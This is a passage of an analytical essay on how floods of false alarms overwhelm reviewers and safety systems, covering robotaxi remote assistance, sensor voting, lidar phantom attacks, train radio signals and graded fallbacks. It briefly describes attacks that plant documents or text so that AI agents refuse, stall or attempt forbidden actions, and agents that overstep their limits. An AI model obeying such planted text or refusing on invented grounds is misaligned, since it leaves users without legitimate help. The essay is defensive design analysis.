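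If 70 such reviewers share one queue and are busy 95 percent of the time, a request waits only about ten seconds for a reviewer, compared with 19 minutes for a single reviewer who is just as busy. But once requests exceed the team's capacity by 10 percent, the backlog grows by 420 requests an hour. A manager who watches only waiting times would get very little warning of this.

The theorems on agents that ask a mentor don't cover surges like this.

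### The San Francisco power cut

A power outage in San Francisco provided a natural experiment in what a flood of requests does, with no attacker involved. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

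Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline of the outage. Signals began to fail at noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 PM, Waymo began returning cars to their depots because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. At about 5:55 PM, the company suspended its ride service and sped up parking cars or returning them to depots. Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came five hours into the outage, but one would expect a large team to show little trouble until it reaches its capacity and then fail suddenly.

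Suspending the service didn't end the trouble at once. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, found that reports of problems with driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 PM. A backlog of requests for human review that outlasted the surge would explain this, but the cars also had to drive away through the same dark streets, which could have caused problems too.

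Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to confuse stops with cars. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and crews or first responders had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so slow answers caused only some of them, and that number is unpublished.

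Many cars drove on by themselves, which suggests that most of them needed only an answer. Many of the stops at dark signals were therefore probably false fallbacks, although a crossing that was safe when the answer came might not have been safe ten minutes earlier.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He seems right about the staffing, but the design of the cars also contributed. Each car sent a separate question about each junction, so the number of questions grew with the fleet, even though the answer was nearly always the same. Waymo says it set up these confirmations during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

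The queue formula is also too optimistic for a fleet on a street, because it treats requests as independent. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free one car before answering another's request could help. A car waiting for an answer also slows the traffic around it, which can lead other cars to stop and send requests.

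### An emergency line in the same queue

The overload affected people who were trying to get the cars out of the way. Between about 3 and 8 PM, the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. SFMTA says they spent most of that time on hold, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Dispatchers first called the hotline about the car at 5:28 PM, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a crew would come.

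At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. So an attacker who floods such a team may also cut off the people who would clear up after the attack.

The power cut can't explain all of this. A Waymo blocked firefighters at the burning substation at about 2:20 PM, well before the surge. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

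### How many people answer

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The 70 include the team that deals with collisions and emergency responders. Agents don't watch the cars continuously and respond only when a car sends a request.

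Whether 43 cars per agent is too many depends on how often a car asks and how long an answer takes. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If an answer took one minute, 70 agents could handle 4,200 requests an hour, or one for every six miles driven. Nobody outside the companies can compare this with the real rate. For the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say.

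The same arithmetic makes the December backlog harder to explain. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer, the work would have taken 117 hours, or about 11 people working from noon to 11 PM. A team of 70 should have coped. So the requests must have been very bunched, taken much longer than a minute each, or come on top of many others from cars stuck in traffic, or else far fewer agents must have been available in December than in February. Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to tell which explanation is right. At the March hearing, its representatives declined to say what the ratio of remote staff to cars was, how long cars had blocked traffic, or when they would increase capacity.

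The February ratio may also be out of date. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports a fleet almost a third larger by August, and the company may have hired more agents since.

California now requires companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Nothing comparable seems to apply to a car's own request for assistance. The January 2026 draft of the detailed rules (California DMV, 2026) requires a company to describe how it decides how many agents must be available, but sets no minimum number or time limit. The section adopted for commercial fleets refers back to these requirements. There are no federal standards for remote assistance.

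During a surge, a company could meet the 30-second rule by moving agents from the cars' queue to the telephones, which would leave more cars waiting in the road. A limit on how long a car may block a lane would prevent this, because the company would have to keep both queues short.

### Stalled cars on the Fourth of July

Waymo's cars stalled in large numbers again on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks show near the Golden Gate Bridge. KQED reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show. Some drivers spent over three hours behind stalled robotaxis, according to Small.

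Waymo's July 4 stalls don't appear to be a second case of overloaded reviewers. In The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026), the company blames severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures, and says that some cars ran out of charge while idling. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a letter from the mayor to the state, which says that the cars struggled with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians. Neither the company nor the letter mentions slow answers from remote staff. That doesn't rule them out, since the company had no duty to report them, but faster answers wouldn't free a car hemmed in by a crowd.

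The flat batteries are relevant to floods of requests. If a car waits long enough for an answer, its battery runs out and it needs a tow truck, so a long queue creates work that reviewers can no longer resolve by answering.

### What it takes to flood a queue

An attacker on foot would find it hard to overwhelm a team of 70 remote agents. If the agents are busy 90 percent of the time, they have 420 spare minutes between them in each hour. The four protesters whom Mission Local followed in 2023 stopped three cars in an hour and a half, or two an hour. At that rate, using up the spare time would take about 20 such groups working at once if each stop took ten minutes of an agent's time, and about 200 if it took one minute. A power cut overwhelmed the team because it confused hundreds of cars. A realistic attack would therefore need to make many cars request help at the same time.

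Floods take far less effort when a program can send the requests. In March 2001, the security company ISS warned about Stick, a tool that read the published rules of the intrusion detector Snort and sent traffic to match them, so that a detector would raise masses of false alerts. Much of this traffic was isolated packets with forged source addresses. Snort's developers responded by letting it ignore packets that didn't belong to an established connection, which is difficult to set up from a forged address. Attackers could still cause false alerts, but each one took more work and was easier to trace. The alert-prioritisation games don't include this kind of attacker.

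Attackers also flood people with requests to approve a login. Many companies require account owners to approve logins on their phones as a second check after the password. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger these requests repeatedly by trying to log in. Uber described such an attack on one of its contractors in September 2022. The contractor rejected the first requests but eventually accepted one, which let the attacker in. In messages to security researchers, the attacker said they had sent requests for over an hour, then posed as Uber's IT staff and told the contractor to accept.

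The attacker here wanted a request approved and was not trying to stop anyone's work. Microsoft said in 2022 that about 1 percent of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. At that rate, an attacker who sends one request to each of 500 employees whose passwords have leaked would expect about five approvals, without wearing anyone down with repeated requests.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, paid rewards for reports of security flaws and received a flood of bad ones that seems to have come from carelessness, not hostility. In July 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's submissions were worthless AI-written text, and that only about 5 percent of all submissions described a real flaw. The project was getting about two reports a week, and each took three or four members of its seven-person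 security team half an hour to three hours.

At an hour per person, two reports a week take about seven hours of work, much of it done by volunteers. If one report in 20 is real, the team spends about 70 hours for each real flaw. At the earlier rate, when more than 15 percent were real, it would have spent fewer than 24. Because of the flood, Stenberg ended the rewards at the end of January 2026, even though they had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. The project went on accepting reports.

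Ending the payments removed a motive for careless reports, but the workload stayed large. By the spring of 2026, Stenberg was describing a different flood of AI-assisted reports, which were often good and took hours each day to handle. Better filters wouldn't have helped much, because the reports deserved an answer.

### When the queue keeps moving

The queue formula assumes that the reviewer takes the same care with each request however many are waiting. A reviewer who cuts the average review from a minute to 20 seconds can handle 180 requests an hour, and at 57 arrivals an hour the mean time to an answer falls from 20 minutes to about 30 seconds. This ends the paralysis, but if 20 seconds isn't enough to judge a request, the review no longer works as a check, though a manager who measures only response times would see an improvement.

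A flood can therefore end in paralysis, where the queue stalls and the system stops serving its users, or in rubber-stamping, where reviewers approve whatever comes, as with Uber's contractor. The outcome depends on the reviewers as well as on the flood. Conscientious reviewers with strict instructions are easier to paralyse, while an attacker can more easily get a dangerous request past hurried ones.

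The largest body of data on approvals comes from coding agents, which write and run programs on a developer's computer. By default, many ask before taking a step that could do damage. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of these requests. The company gave this as a reason to replace most of them with an automatic check, since people who approve nearly everything may stop reading the requests.

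A 93 percent approval rate doesn't show that users have stopped checking requests. If only one request in a hundred is dangerous, a user who refused every dangerous one could still approve at least 93 percent. To measure rubber-stamping, researchers would have to insert requests that should be refused and count how many of them users approve.

Other figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 suggest that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step, which may be a better use of their attention if they do keep watching.

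Hospitals have studied the same problem for longer. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to automatic alerts. With each additional reminder per patient visit, the likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30 percent. It also fell when more of the reminders were repeats. Workload itself had no clear effect, and acceptance of a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. The study was based on records, not an experiment, and some of the reminders clinicians ignored were presumably not worth following.

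Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) ran a three-week experiment, described in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, in which participants installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. Participants heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Both studies point to repetition as a main cause, and repetition is easy for an attacker to produce.

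None of these people were supervising driverless cars, and there seems to be no published measurement of whether remote assistants give worse answers when they are busy. Wrong answers can do harm. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes a federal investigation in which investigators found that a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The companies had assured the senator that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Nothing in the account suggests that the assistant was overloaded.

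### Fewer requests, better order and spare staff

The easiest remedy is for the system to send reviewers fewer requests. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports the company's statement that cars notified of a regional outage need not send requests to remote staff about dark signals. One human decision then replaces thousands of separate reviews. However, this works only for causes the company has anticipated, and marking a region by mistake would make every car there less cautious at once.

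A similar approach works for coding agents. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining Claude Code to approved files and network addresses cut permission requests by 84 percent in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do no harm outside those limits.

The automatic check that Anthropic introduced in 2026 decides most cases itself. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and let through 17 percent of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it hands over to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. This is sensible protection against an agent that keeps trying to get round the check, but an attacker could stop an unattended agent's work by planting text that leads it to attempt three forbidden actions in a row.

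A limit on requests from each source helps against a single attacker. In the example with one reviewer and 45 honest requests an hour, an attacker who sends 12 more raises the mean time from 4 minutes to 20. If the system accepts only two an hour from any one source, the mean time stays under 5 minutes. But an attacker with ten accounts can still send 20 an hour, which together with the honest requests is more than the reviewer can handle. The limit therefore helps less when new accounts are easier to get. A limit can also lock out the person it is meant to protect. If a company blocks an account after five login requests, anyone with the stolen password can lock out the owner by sending five.

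Limiting how many requests each source can send would not have helped in the power cut, when hundreds of cars each sent a few legitimate requests. Triage, or answering the most urgent requests first, matters more in that case. Suppose a reviewer can answer 60 requests an hour, six urgent ones arrive each hour, and the reviewer drops everything else to deal with them. An urgent request is then answered in 1/(60 − 6) hours on average, or just over a minute, however many ordinary requests are waiting.

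Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems, but gave no details. The most urgent request may come from a car that is blocking an ambulance or five other robotaxis, so triage has to account for where the cars are in relation to one another as well as the content of each request. Triage also fails if an attacker can make a request look urgent, for example by falsely reporting that a passenger is under attack.

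Spare capacity protects against every kind of flood, but it is expensive. To keep the mean time at 4 minutes when arrivals rise from 45 to 57 an hour, the reviewer's capacity has to rise from 60 to 72 an hour. If arrivals double to 90, it has to rise to 105, and the extra staff would have little to do on most days. Drawing on a worldwide pool of reviewers reduces the cost, because surges in different cities seldom coincide.

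Waymo has also introduced internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about signals. A manager who watches the number of incoming requests can call for more staff before waiting times rise. If extra staff can't come quickly enough, the only option left is to stop the requests at their source, as Waymo did when it suspended its service 55 minutes after the surge began. A suspension would fully achieve the aim of an attacker who wanted the taxis off the streets.

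## Tests of corroboration, authentication and graded fallbacks

Extra reviewers and suspended services help only once a flood of false alarms has begun. Designers can also make it harder for one false signal to trigger a disruptive response. They can require corroboration, meaning that independent sources must agree before the system takes such a step. They can make the system check who sent a warning. Or they can use a graded fallback, a series of increasingly disruptive responses, so that a doubtful signal makes the system slow down or ask a person before it stops. Any of these measures can delay or prevent the response to a real hazard, so a useful test has to measure that effect too.

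### Voting rules

Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems for refineries and chemical plants have long weighed missed hazards against needless shutdowns, called spurious trips. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) lists the usual ways to combine sensors. In a one-out-of-two system, either sensor can shut the plant down. In a two-out-of-two system both must agree, and in a two-out-of-three system any two must agree.

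Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm in 1 percent of checks and misses 1 percent of real hazards, and the sensors' errors are independent. A one-out-of-two system trips falsely if either sensor raises a false alarm, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. It misses a hazard only if both sensors miss it, which has a probability of 0.01², or 0.01 percent. A two-out-of-two system has the reverse figures. A two-out-of-three system makes an error when at least two sensors do, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent for each kind of error.

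The last two columns of the table show what happens if an adversary controls one sensor.

| Rule | False trips | Missed hazards | False trips with one sensor faked | Missed hazards with one sensor silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| One out of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| Two out of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 1% | 100% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1.99% | 1.99% |

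A rule that needs *k* of *n* sensors to agree withstands *k* − 1 faked sensors and *n* − *k* silenced ones. A system needs three sensors to withstand one of each and five to withstand two of each.

A system that withstands one faked sensor is still more likely to trip falsely. When an adversary fakes one of three sensors, a false alarm from either of the others is enough to trip the system, so the false-trip rate rises from 0.03 to 1.99 percent. An adversary who keeps this up for 100 independent checks has an 87 percent chance of causing at least one false trip.

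The international standard for these plants, IEC 61511, requires designers to specify a spurious trip rate. However, *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) observes that safety engineers are often preoccupied with missed hazards and unfamiliar with the concept.

### Shared causes

These figures depend on the sensors failing independently, and in practice one cause can affect several at once. Engineers allow for this with a number called beta, the share of a sensor's failures that have a common cause. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, gives the probability that a one-out-of-two system fails to respond to a hazard as about

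(4/3)*p*² + β*p*,

where *p* is the probability for a single sensor. The factor of 4/3 arises because undetected faults build up between tests. With *p* at 1 percent and β at 10 percent, the first term is 0.013 percent and the second is 0.1 percent, so common causes account for nearly nine-tenths of the misses.

Common causes also produce false trips. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms occur in all three sensors at once, the false-trip rate of a two-out-of-three system rises from 0.03 percent to about 0.12 percent. *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* finds that common causes account for most of the false trips that originate in sensors and in the logic that combines them.

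An adversary can deliberately create a common cause for several false signals. A roadside mirror would cause false readings in three identical lidars as easily as in one. The simulated home robot treated two different warnings as corroborating each other, although both could have come from one loudspeaker.

Using different kinds of sensor makes this harder but not impossible. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that fakes the same object in both camera and lidar. In the lidar half of the test, a detector reported 176 of 200 false vehicles. The researchers added the false points to lidar data, so the result doesn't show how often the camera and lidar attacks would succeed together on a road.

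### Cross-checks on vehicles

*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a form of two-out-of-two rule on a vehicle. When the radar detects an obstacle, a small model checks that part of the camera image, and the car brakes only if the model confirms that something is there. The model confirmed 99.4 percent of real obstacles. The car braked in all 33 staged emergencies, but also in all three sessions staged without a threat.

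Three sessions are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and 33 emergencies without a miss are consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 9 percent. Still, the result shows that a camera model tuned to almost never reject a real obstacle may also reject few false ones. According to the paper, a higher threshold should reduce needless braking but lead to some missed obstacles. The paper leaves operators to judge that trade-off.

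A camera can also fail to confirm a real object, for example in poor light. A car that brakes only when its camera and radar both detect an obstacle would then not brake for one that only the radar had detected. An attacker who wanted to cause a collision could exploit this by waiting until dark.

Some defences try to detect phantoms from a single sensor's data. The Ben-Gurion researchers who projected a pedestrian in front of a Tesla built one called GhostBusters. Four small neural networks analyse a road sign's surroundings, surface, brightness and apparent depth, and another model combines their outputs. In a test on 5,108 images of real and projected signs, GhostBusters caught 99.4 percent of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs. It took 1.2 milliseconds per sign, so it would add almost no delay to braking.

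Rejecting a real sign is the dangerous error here, because the car might then drive past a stop sign. Even if all 5,108 images had shown real signs, a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1 in 1,700. The real signs also came from night drives through city streets, so the result may not hold in other conditions. As built, GhostBusters checks only road signs and could not have rejected the projected pedestrian.

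*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) describes a similar check for lidar. A real car blocks the laser and leaves an empty region, or shadow, behind it, while points injected by an attacker usually don't leave a matching shadow. The method caught 94 percent of simulated ghost objects and wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of genuine ones. A car that ignored every flagged object would ignore about one real object in 14, which is far too many if nothing else can trigger the brakes.

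Many detectors combine sensors or scans inside one trained model, with no explicit vote. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) added phantom vehicles to recorded drives and tested nine such detectors. In a separate test, they removed the lidar points of real vehicles. The table shows how four detectors performed in the hardest test with a phantom at a fixed place on the road, and in the test that removed points across the widest angle.

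| Detector | Input | Phantom reported | Real vehicle missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | One lidar scan | 32% | 77% |
| CenterPoint-4f | Four lidar scans | 45% | 59% |
| LoGoNet | One lidar scan and camera | 37% | 68% |
| PTT | 32 lidar scans | 50% | 50% |

Adding scans to CenterPoint made it better at finding hidden vehicles but worse at rejecting phantoms. The same trade-off held across all nine detectors. Those that used several scans relied mostly on the latest one, so they could accept a phantom with little support from earlier scans.

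Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training method, which pastes copies of vehicles into other scenes, teaches detectors to accept inserted objects. They reached this explanation by ruling out another. Training the same detectors without the pasting would test it directly.

### Waiting for more evidence

A car can also require an object to appear in several consecutive scans. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) simulated a last-resort brake that used this rule for many of its decisions. When objects crossed the car's path, it braked needlessly in 1.12 percent of the runs that called for no braking. But it braked in only 26,276 of the 34,663 collisions that braking could have prevented, missing 24 percent. Its designers accept this because they expect the main driving software to handle anything that stays visible for several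 scans.

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a driving competition entry that shows the opposite choice. It reports that, with its first settings, the system would have braked at least a second before 38 of 41 front collisions, but also in 29 of 46 sampled runs in which nothing went wrong.

If a system relies on an object's history, an attacker can also target that history. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), an attack made the vehicle ahead disappear from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the cars collided in 27.3 percent of highway-following runs.

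The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a similar weakness, though no attacker was involved. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement with each change. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

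The car then withheld emergency braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and said it had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. During that second, the car could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. The car covered about 19 metres in that second at 43 miles per hour.

The delay was not the main reason she died. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation, braking within that limit from the start of the one-second delay would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to between 31 and 35. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

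A more selective delay does less harm. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter against mirrors that create phantom obstacles. The filter looks for objects that seem to lie behind flat surfaces, since an opaque surface would hide anything real there. It also checks whether these objects are unusually dark, because light loses strength at each bounce off the mirror, and whether they persist over several scans.

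On nine recordings of the real attack, the filter removed 96.3 percent of the phantoms' points and only 483 of 22.9 million others. In simulation, a car running Autoware stopped for the phantom in all 20 drives without the filter and in none of the 20 with it. The filter still worked in ten simulated drives when Bouferroum and colleagues made the phantom about twice as bright to evade the darkness check. Two older defences against laser attacks missed all 191 recorded phantoms they were tested on.

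A detector that had found 3,296 real objects without the filter found 3,275 of them with it. The filter also holds back every point in the direction of a suspected mirror until it has enough scans. Those points reached the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. At 20 kilometres an hour, the car travels 3.3 metres during the extra delay, so it could brake late for a pedestrian who steps out in front of the board.

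### Stopping trains by radio

Sensors can't corroborate a warning about something they don't detect, so the system may have to check who sent it instead. In Poland, railway staff can halt nearby trains with an emergency radio signal. Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* reports that the signal had no encryption or authentication, and quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik as saying that $30 of radio equipment could send it.

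One night in late August 2023, someone used a radio to stop trains near Szczecin. According to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*, more than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at around 02:00. If 20 trains each stood for two and a half hours, one cheap, reusable radio caused 50 hours of train delays.

Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed that weekend. Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reports that more unauthorised signals stopped 25 trains in four regions the following Tuesday.

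The police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, over signals sent on the Sunday. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) says that the Russian anthem reportedly played over railway radios, but that the incidents were most likely a prank, according to a leading cybersecurity website. The problem predated that weekend, and Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes an official audit that covered disruption from unauthorised stop signals between 2020 and 2023.

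Requiring a cryptographic code would have blocked a stranger with a cheap radio. A receiver can check such a code in a fraction of a second, so the check need not delay a properly equipped sender. But the requirement would also block a genuine warning from someone who has no code or whose radio isn't working properly. A reader of Schneier's *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (2023) recalled *The Railway Children*, in which children wave a red flag to stop a train and prevent a disaster. A walker who finds a landslide on the track is in the same position. If 5 percent of genuine warnings came from people without a working code, a strict rule would reject that 5 percent.

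Having a person verify the warning takes much longer. A train travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 30 seconds, and needs about 800 metres to stop if it brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared. A 30-second telephone check would therefore more than double the distance it covers after the warning.

A railway could instead let an unverified signal slow trains while staff investigate. At 40 kilometres an hour, the same train could stop within 90 metres. Slowing down for 5 kilometres would delay it by about five minutes, so a false signal would do far less damage than the one near Szczecin did. This is only a calculation, and at 40 kilometres an hour a train might still hit an obstacle just round a bend.

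Authentication also fails when the person with the code misuses it. Zubrzycka-Wasil describes 30 Polish trains that wouldn't run after a rival of their manufacturer serviced them. Hackers hired by the rival found software that immobilised trains in certain conditions, such as after more than ten days at a competitor's repair site. This raised suspicions that the manufacturer had deliberately disabled the trains to win back maintenance work. A check on the software's origin would have approved it, because it came from the manufacturer.

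### Slowing down before stopping

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2019), in *Vision Zero*, argue for earlier and gentler braking. Automatic emergency brakes act only a second or two before a collision, and some brake so hard that another car may hit the vehicle from behind. Developers therefore tune them to avoid false alarms and accept more missed hazards. If a car instead braked gently as soon as it got too close to the vehicle ahead, a false alarm would do less harm, and developers could tune the system to miss fewer hazards. The Mobileye researchers estimate that this would prevent about 99 percent of front-to-rear crashes, based on their model and assumptions about the sensors rather than a road trial.

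A graded fallback extends the idea to a full series of steps. The table shows an example design for a driverless taxi, with made-up costs.

| Step | When the car takes it | Total loss if the response ends here | When the car resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | One sensor reports an obstacle | $2 | The report has been absent for two seconds |
| Restrict | The report persists as the car approaches | $5 | The car has passed the place at walking pace |
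| Ask | The sensors still disagree at close range | $10 | A person confirms that the way is clear |
| Stop | Two sensors agree, or nobody answers | $50 | Both sensors are clear, or a person has checked |

The rules for resuming matter as much as the rules for stopping. If a self-driving car stays put until somebody resets it, an attacker can delay it for an hour with a one-second signal. But a car that moves off automatically could hurt a person lying where its sensors can't detect them. It therefore makes sense to let the early steps of a fallback expire, but to require a check before the car moves again after a full stop near people.

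If 70 of 100 false triggers end at the first step, 15 at the second, 10 at the third and 5 at the last, the average loss is $5.65 per trigger. If each trigger costs the adversary $1, the leverage is about 6, compared with 50 for a car that always stops. By the earlier threshold for heeding an alarm, the operator could also tolerate about 50 slowdowns an hour instead of two stops, provided that slowing down still prevents the accident.

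Tests give some support for milder responses. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared designs in which a second, independent set of driving software can overrule the first. In two tests, the second set wrongly reported an object. Two designs with a fixed response braked severely and were available less often, while designs that could choose among alternative plans did better. A design with only one set of software wasn't affected, because the false object appeared only in the second set. As with the one-out-of-two rule, an extra safety channel can give an attacker another way to stop the car.

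*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* also tested a very mild first step that prevented the car from accelerating when a collision was less than three seconds away. With the final settings, this rule intervened in only 47 additional video frames across the runs without incidents. However, the competition did not reduce a car's score to zero if another vehicle hit it from behind, so the scores did not fully reflect the harm of needless braking.

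Even a short response can cause a collision. In the MirrorGuard simulations, the car without the filter typically stopped for only 0.88 seconds, but when Bouferroum and colleagues added a following car, it rear-ended the first in all five drives. The early steps of a graded fallback therefore have to be gentle enough for the traffic behind.

Milder fallbacks also create a new way to stall the system, because slowing down needs weaker evidence than stopping and so may be much easier to trigger. If a signal that costs ten cents is enough to slow the taxi, its leverage is 20, compared with an average of 6 for the more expensive triggers. An attacker who repeats the signal can keep the car crawling without ever making it stop, much as false warnings kept one of the simulated robots acknowledging messages instead of working. If the signals cause the system to ask for review, they also take up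 the time of reviewers who may already be busy.

The operator could count unconfirmed slowdowns at each location and send someone to inspect it after the tenth. This limits repeated false alarms at one spot, but the car should keep slowing there until the inspection is complete. Otherwise an attacker could cause ten false alarms and then leave a real obstacle.

### Partial answers and separated text

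Language models can also give graded responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to judge the safety of their answer instead of simply accepting or refusing the request. The training penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards direct or indirect help. A model can therefore give general information and leave out dangerous details. GPT-5 refused less than the earlier model o3 and was much more helpful. It was also safer on requests that could have either harmless or harmful uses, and its remaining failures were less severe.

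The comparison covered users' own requests, not planted text. TabooRAG, an attack that plants documents containing an invented reason to refuse, later blocked most of GPT-5.2's answers. If GPT-5.2 had similar training, learning to give partial answers didn't teach it to doubt false claims about why an answer would be harmful.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the response towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This wouldn't reduce the number of false refusals, but it could make each one less disruptive. If the model named the document that had led it to refuse, the user could check whether the supposed court order existed. Such an explanation might also have helped one operator, who spent twelve hours finding a planted refusal string, to find it sooner.

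Separating untrusted text from instructions had mixed results against jamming attacks, though a separate channel for the robot's operator removed about two-thirds of the false stops. Separation can stop planted text from acting as a command, but TabooRAG's documents can work without giving commands.

Distrusting a whole input channel can also hide real warnings, since the simulated robots told to distrust all audio ignored nearly all genuine hazards too. A model that treats documents only as data should still be able to report that one contains a safety warning, even if it doesn't act on the warning.

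### Attackers who want a hazard ignored

An attacker who wants an accident benefits from any change that makes a system less ready to stop. For example, when an adversary silences one sensor, moving from one-out-of-two to two-out-of-three voting raises the miss rate from 1 to 1.99 percent. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, this increase is as bad as 99 needless stops for every real hazard the adversary targets. In return, when an adversary fakes one sensor, the system trips falsely in 1.99 percent of checks instead of all of them.

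Without an adversary, two-out-of-three also misses more hazards, 0.03 percent compared with 0.01 percent. At the same ratio of harms, it is still the better rule if fewer than about one check in 100 involves a real hazard, because it prevents so many needless stops. A car that checks its path ten times a second on an ordinary street probably meets that condition. The comparison ignores failures with a common cause, which a designer would have to estimate before relying on it.

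Keeping the strictest rule doesn't fully protect against this attacker either, because they can cause so many false alarms that the operator weakens the response, and then create a real hazard. Uber delayed braking by one second out of concern about false alarms, even though nobody was attacking. A rule that filters out false alarms can therefore help preserve the response to real hazards.

The system can still respond mildly to a warning that nothing else confirms. For example, a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour might get a lidar report of an object 40 metres ahead that its camera does not detect. Slowing gently to 15 kilometres an hour would take about 27 metres and 3.5 seconds, enough time for 35 more scans at ten a second. The car would then be 13 metres from the object and need only about 3.5 metres to stop. An attacker who has blinded the camera to a real object therefore gains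 much less than if the car had ignored the report.

This works less well at speed. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 78 metres to stop, assuming half a second to react and firm braking. If the lidar first reports an object at 80 metres, there is no time to wait for the camera. The designer has to choose between braking hard on one sensor's report, which an attacker can fake, and risking a collision. Lower speeds would give the car more time but make journeys longer even when there is no attack.

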